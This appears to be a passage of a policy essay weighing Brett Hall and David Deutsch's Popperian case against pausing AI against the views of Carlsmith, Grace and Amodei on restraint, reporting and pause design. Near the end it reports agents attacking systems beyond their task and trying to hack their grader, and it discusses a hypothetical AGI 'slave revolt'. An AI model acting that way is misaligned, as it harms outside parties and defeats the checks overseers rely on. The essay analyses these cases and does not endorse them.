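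Hall also has a reason to hope the reply is right. If present systems could create explanations without limit, they would be people by his and Deutsch's definition. The companies that rent them out would then be renting out people, which is much worse than taking a risk.

### If an AI were a person

Deutsch drew that conclusion long before chatbots. "My guess is that every AI is a person," he wrote in *The Beginning of Infinity*, as quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*. He now calls an artificial person an AGI and uses "AI" for tools such as ChatGPT. He gives the fullest version of the argument about rights in the dialogue with Steven Pinker that Walker hosted.

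Hall starts from his view that no mind could have thoughts beyond human understanding. If an AGI were faster, he told Patel, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. He concludes that an AGI would be a person with rights, and that making it carry out huge computations for us would be slavery. "The only possible outcome I see for that is a slave revolt," he told Pinker. He considers this the most plausible way for AI to end in disaster. On his account, locking up an AGI for safety would be wrong and would probably cause the conflict it was meant to prevent.

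Pinker asked why a machine should mind being a slave. He argued that a system's goals are separate from its intelligence, so its makers could set its goal as they set a thermostat, and it would never want anything else. Deutsch answered that a creative system cannot also be obedient. Nobody can say in advance which ideas a solution will need, he said. A machine built in 1900 to find new ways of generating electricity would never have thought of uranium if its makers had limited it to ideas that seemed relevant. Pinker accepted this about knowledge but saw no reason why goals had to be equally free. Deutsch replied that a creative system needs values it can change, because it has to choose between conflicting aims.

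The uranium example shows that a creative machine must be free to change its mind about how to reach a goal. It is less clear whether it must also be free to abandon the purpose its makers gave it, since a chemist can try every kind of idea while wanting only a cure. But if Deutsch is right, the argument that controlling an AGI is immoral also implies that no developer can be sure it will keep the values it started with, which is one of the main worries of those who advocate a pause.

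Deutsch's solution is to bring AGIs up as members of society. He thinks it would be a crime against the AGI and humanity to create one without giving it the means to join. Society is already "incredibly good" at this with children, he says, since at most about one in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to it. In a world of about eight billion, that is around eighty people. The rest of us can cope with them partly because each has only one body and thinks no faster than the people trying to stop him, whereas an AGI might run as thousands of copies. People could use its technology to catch up, as Deutsch says, but that would take time.

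He and Pinker also doubt that an AI could improve itself at runaway speed, because better hardware requires science, and experiments take time however fast the scientist thinks. This does limit progress on new chips and medicines, but it limits software less, because software experiments are themselves computations. *AI 2027* relies mainly on automating software research.

None of this is an argument against a pause. A law that delays the first AGI does not enslave or confine anyone, because the AGI does not exist yet. Deutsch told Pinker that on the brink of AGI it will be "imperative to tweak our laws", including those on education, so that the new people do not become enemies of civilisation. If the laws have to be ready first, that is at least some reason to wait until they are.

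### Who gains from regulation

Some of Hall's admirers also argue that regulation protects established companies, because large laboratories can help write the rules and afford to follow them, while newcomers cannot. They add that strict rules drive research to freer countries, so the strict country loses the industry and the world is no safer. Hall makes neither point in his notes to his *AI 2027* series, so it is safer to attribute both to his followers. One follower who shares most of his views objects to his attributing cynical motives to people who want regulation, and thinks many of them are sincere.

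Only some rules would protect large companies. A licence that every developer must buy would protect them, but California's 2025 law on advanced AI spares newcomers by putting its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A pause on training more capable systems would hold back the leading laboratories first and give others time to catch up. The risk of relocation is a good argument against strict rules in a single country, but an international agreement would address it. The arguments about relocation and protecting large companies also weaken each other, because a law cannot shield a company from competition if its rivals can easily move abroad and sell from there.

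The same admirers wrongly describe *AI 2027* as a programme for slowing AI, paying everyone a basic income and moving towards global government. *AI 2027* says at the start that its scenario is a prediction, not a recommendation, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors did not endorse everything in the ending where developers slow down. They have since argued openly for delay. By August 2026 Kokotajlo was on a Lawfare podcast discussing their plan to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Critics can fairly attack that plan as policy, but it came more than a year after Hall's series.

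Hall does not name any AI rule in his notes that he would accept. His reaction to another technology law suggests he would require strong reasons for one. When Australia barred children under 16 from certain social media platforms in December 2025, he examined the prime minister's reasons for the ban in an episode of ToKCast called "Australia: The Land of Bans". Deutsch discussed "the dangers of regulating AI" in an interview with the podcaster Arjun Khemani, and he told Pinker that he did not want to lose ChatGPT "just because somebody thinks it's going to kill us". But Deutsch expects AGI to need new laws, so he cannot object to every law about AI.

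## Correcting errors or preventing them: where Hall and the advocates of restraint disagree

Hall also offers an alternative to restrictions. In September 2024 he released two ToKCast episodes, two days apart, on what a free society should stand for. In the ToKCast listing, he describes the first as a response to the writers Douglas Murray and Jordan Peterson, who wanted a positive vision for society but seemed to him not to know what it should contain. He gave his own answer in the second, *Do Not Destroy The Means of Error Correction*. The title comes from a line of Deutsch's, and the idea goes back to Popper.

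### Getting rid of bad rulers

Popper thought political philosophers since Plato had been wrong to ask who should rule, whether the wise, the majority or the working class. He asked instead how people can arrange their institutions to remove bad rulers and bad policies without violence. Deutsch calls the test of whether institutions allow this "Popper's criterion". An election can pass it even when voters choose badly, because they can dismiss the government next time. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch uses the criterion to defend plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most votes in each district wins. A small swing in votes can then remove a party from office, whereas under proportional representation a party that loses votes can often stay in government by joining a coalition.

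Deutsch turns the criterion into a moral rule in the book's tenth chapter, a dialogue between Socrates and the god Hermes. The rule is that people must not destroy the means of correcting mistakes, and Socrates wonders whether all other moral truths follow from it. People who agree about little else can accept this rule, provided they each admit they might be wrong.

Hall writes in his notes that the line joins a moral "Do not" to an idea from the theory of knowledge, and that some of the institutions of a dynamic society emerge from it. In a December 2023 episode called *Progress*, he had named free speech, free trade and democracy as such institutions. He treats free speech as a way of identifying errors, and his case studies include North and South Korea. Critics can point out a mistake, voters can dismiss the government that made it, and customers can leave a firm that sells bad goods,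 without anyone having to know in advance what the mistakes will be.

His notes to the 2024 episode do not mention AI, but someone with these views would have reason to dislike a ban on training more capable systems, because it stops the experiments that might show the ban to be a mistake. A single licensing authority has a similar fault, because everyone has to follow its mistakes and no rival is free to try something else and show that it works. Howard (2023) applied this kind of argument directly to AI in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He thought that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power and might undo some of the gains of the Enlightenment, and he wanted policies that could change as people learned more.

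Hall's rule is harder to apply to AI policy. His three institutions suit a product that fails in public, such as a chatbot that gives bad advice, because users can complain and leave. They do less about a company that trains a dangerous system in private, because critics don't know the system exists.

### The case for brakes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, starts from the point that safety research takes time, and that humanity will be destroyed if developers don't have enough time at each stage to make sure the next systems won't destroy it. Some opponents of restraint admit that this could realistically happen. Carlsmith says their position in that case amounts to "our plan is to die". He works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.

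Above all, he wants the option to stop, which he calls "building the brakes". A society can build brakes and not use them until the evidence is stronger. This partly agrees with Popper, who also wanted people to be able to stop a bad policy once they had recognised it.

Carlsmith thinks such brakes are possible partly because the most advanced AI needs huge amounts of computing power, and governments could control the very specific supply chain that produces the chips. At a conference panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training the most advanced systems. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Officials can inspect large data centres without watching everyone, so his claim seems exaggerated at first. But Carlsmith concedes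 that research on algorithms is much harder to monitor, and that better algorithms let people do more with any computing power outside the controls. Hodak's claim would therefore become more accurate the longer a ban lasted, because officials would have to find smaller and smaller projects.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, is less worried about getting the rules exactly right. She argues that the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" beside those of regulating it too little. She expects that badly designed rules will very often just slow AI down by accident, and she groups this with over-regulation. Hall would deny that slowing the growth of knowledge is a small harm, because he thinks it leaves people exposed to every other danger for longer.

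Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, holds a position between Hall's and that of the advocates of restraint. He thinks stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first and because of the good it could do. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) he argued for slowing it, partly because AI had begun to speed up work on its successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that those governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

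Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which outlines a law for the leading companies. The law would make a company wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026). Anthropic has begun with 14 days, during which it can still use the new model for safety and security work. Amodei said the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026).

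### Surviving the first serious error

Hall and the advocates of restraint agree that an error that kills everyone cannot be corrected, but they disagree about whether AI's first serious error could be one.

Amodei's other reason for slowing down was an incident in the summer of 2026 involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By his account, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. METR, the testing organisation, published an investigation in August, and by September Amodei was arguing that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it. So far, this supports Hall's view, because the failure was small, outsiders examined it, and it changed at least one influential person's mind.

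Amodei draws the opposite lesson from it. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better behaved could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could recover even from that, but he expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without better safeguards. Hall's approach works if failures grow in steps small enough for people to learn from each one before the next. It also helps that defenders will have AI, and Amodei thinks well-built systems are likely to be among the best tools against badly built ones. But the size of the steps depends on the technology, and Deutsch's philosophy gives no reason to expect them to be small.

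Amodei also writes that the agents tried to hack into the "grader", the system that evaluates their performance. A grader is a simple means of error correction. If Deutsch's rule forbids destroying such means, it gives developers a reason to hold back any system that attacks a grader, at least until they know how to prevent such attacks. Human extinction would destroy all means of error correction. An advocate of restraint can therefore cite the rule against a reckless developer as fairly as Hall can cite it against a ban.

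### Undoing a pause

A pause looks much less dangerous if people can end it when it turns out to be a mistake. Grace thinks they almost certainly could. She compares her opponents to someone on fire who doesn't want her to put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as her opponents say.

*Bostrom Goes Unheard* describes an interview in which Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, said it was unlikely but possible that people would overreact and never build AGI. He would consider that a tragedy. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong post by wolajacy (2026), gives an economic reason to expect this outcome and reverses Yudkowsky and Soares's title to "if no one builds it, everyone dies". It argues that only two basic forces drive AI forward, better chips and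 growing investment, and that investment depends on momentum, so a pause would scare investors away and the money would be hard to bring back.

But that argument's own premises imply that chips would keep improving, so AI would still return, only more slowly. Carlsmith mentions the opposite worry, that progress may build up during a pause and then arrive all at once in a society that has not adapted to it. Both worries are reasonable, but they can't both be entirely right, because if investors leave and research declines, little progress will have built up by the time the pause ends.

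Some restrictions have been lifted quickly, while others have lasted for decades. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some gene-splicing experiments. They wanted to start again and had already planned a meeting to decide how. After that meeting, held the next year at Asilomar in California, scientists resumed the work under safety rules. Australia's parliament banned nuclear power stations in 1998, and the ban still stood more than 25 years later. It had no end date, so its opponents have to win a vote to remove it.

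This suggests that a pause would fit Popper's criterion better if it expired unless legislators voted to renew it. If the pause were a mistake, its opponents would then only need to prevent a majority for renewal. An expiry date would not satisfy someone who thinks a single year's delay would drive investors away for good, but it would address much of the fear that officials would never give up their powers. Anthropic's 14-day wait is even easier to undo. According to Parekh, Amodei calls the company's steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

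### Whether laws can correct errors

Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously still want governments to wait. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within twenty years and considers AI-assisted bioweapons a real threat. Yet he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", because it should respond to impulses that come first from the people. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, goes further and refers to "the future that must be preserved from the threat of law". It argues against the common view that fast technological change needs equally fast lawmaking.

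Waiting for errors is risky when the technology moves much faster than the legislature. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that laws often move slowly for good reasons, since governments have grave powers, but that Congress can take several years to act. At the 3.6-month doubling time in METR's figures, the length of the tasks that AI systems can do would grow about a hundredfold in two years. A legislature that waits for a failure and then needs two years to respond will be writing rules for obsolete systems. This slowness also supports Hall's position, because a legislature may take just as long to repeal a bad law.

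Reporting rules avoid much of this problem. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and possible measures to correct them, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. California's 2025 law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A November 2026 episode of the podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech, *When The Chips Are Down*, covered New York's AI safety law taking effect and Australia's plan, after a breach at OpenAI, to make companies report AI breaches and to set up a regulator.

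A reporting rule lets other companies and the public learn from one company's mistake, as airlines learn from each other's crashes, without forbidding any experiments. Hall should find it the easiest of the proposed rules to accept, because the institutions he favors depend on people finding out about errors. But a report comes after the error, and cannot prevent a first error so severe that nobody gets the chance to learn from it.

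Legislators can correct their own mistakes too. California's governor vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024, and the state passed a narrower one a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, most of which had not yet taken effect. Popper favoured roughly this kind of lawmaking, which he called piecemeal social engineering. It consists of limited reforms, each aimed at a particular evil, whose results people can check. He also thought the state should protect the economically weak from the strong, so a follower of Popper has no general reason to oppose regulation.

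A regulator that can approve AI progress as well as halt it is harder to design than one that can only halt it. Carlsmith calls halting progress "red-lighting" and approving further steps once they are safe enough "green-lighting". An authority that can only red-light cannot correct the error of halting progress for too long. But an international body that could approve new systems would have to evaluate them, which Carlsmith thinks would be difficult unless countries shared their algorithms and other secrets. Such a body might also concentrate AI development in fewer hands, which is one of his main fears about restraint and very close to Howard's objection.

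Amodei's plan raises the question of who should regulate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race that its head wanted to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Popper would have asked instead how a bad regulator can be removed, and that question also casts doubt on self-regulation. Voters can remove a government that sets the wrong pace but not the head of a company, and a company can drop a voluntary commitment whenever it likes. By Popper's criterion, Amodei's proposals are therefore better as law than as company policy, provided that voters can change the law.

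### What a ten-year pause would cost

These disagreements affect whether pausing AI would improve humanity's chance of survival. Suppose hazards other than AI, such as war and pandemics, carry a 0.1% risk of ruin each year, and advanced AI would bring the knowledge to remove that risk at once. The chance of ruin from those hazards during a ten-year pause is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%. The pause would therefore have to cut the risk from AI by more than one percentage point to improve the chance of survival. A cut from 10% to 8% would be enough, but a cut from 10% to 9.5% would be too small.

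These assumptions favour the opponents of a pause. A yearly risk of 0.1% comes to about 9.5% over a century. AI would probably not remove all of that risk immediately, and a pause in training new systems would not stop other scientific research or the use of existing AI.

However, this calculation leaves out people whom AI might save. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent one death in ten, a ten-year delay would lead to about 60 million deaths that AI would have prevented, equal to 0.75% of everyone now alive. For someone who counts only living people, the pause would then have to cut AI risk by about 1.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who also counts future generations will give extinction far more weight, so the required cut falls back towards one point.

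The calculation also assumes that the pause ends. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it never does, and that the other hazards stay at 0.1% a year. This adds only about half a percentage point to the risk of ruin over the first century, but almost five points over five thousand years, because ruin is nearly certain over that long a period at that rate. The fear of a permanent halt is a serious objection only if "permanent" means many centuries, and Grace's remark that people will not forget about AI is strongest over that length of time.

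Deutsch and Hall would reject both the 0.1% and the 10%, since both depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Liron Shapira argued over such numbers with Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, two other admirers of Deutsch, in Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful?* (2024). Shapira defended the Bayesian view that people can sensibly put a probability on an AI catastrophe, while Masrani and Chugg defended a Popperian view. Shapira has also debated Hall about whether AI creates new knowledge.

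Even people who don't believe the calculation's inputs can use it to find out what each side has to assume. Grace needs a rough comparison of this kind to call the stakes of over-regulation minuscule, and Hall needs one to say that slowing AI would do more harm than it prevents.

Without numbers, people can still ask for explanations, as Deutsch recommends. Anyone who wants a pause should explain how the delay would make AI safer. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could answer "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then were too weak to show the faults that worried people. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong, and believes even one or two more years of research on them could greatly reduce the danger.
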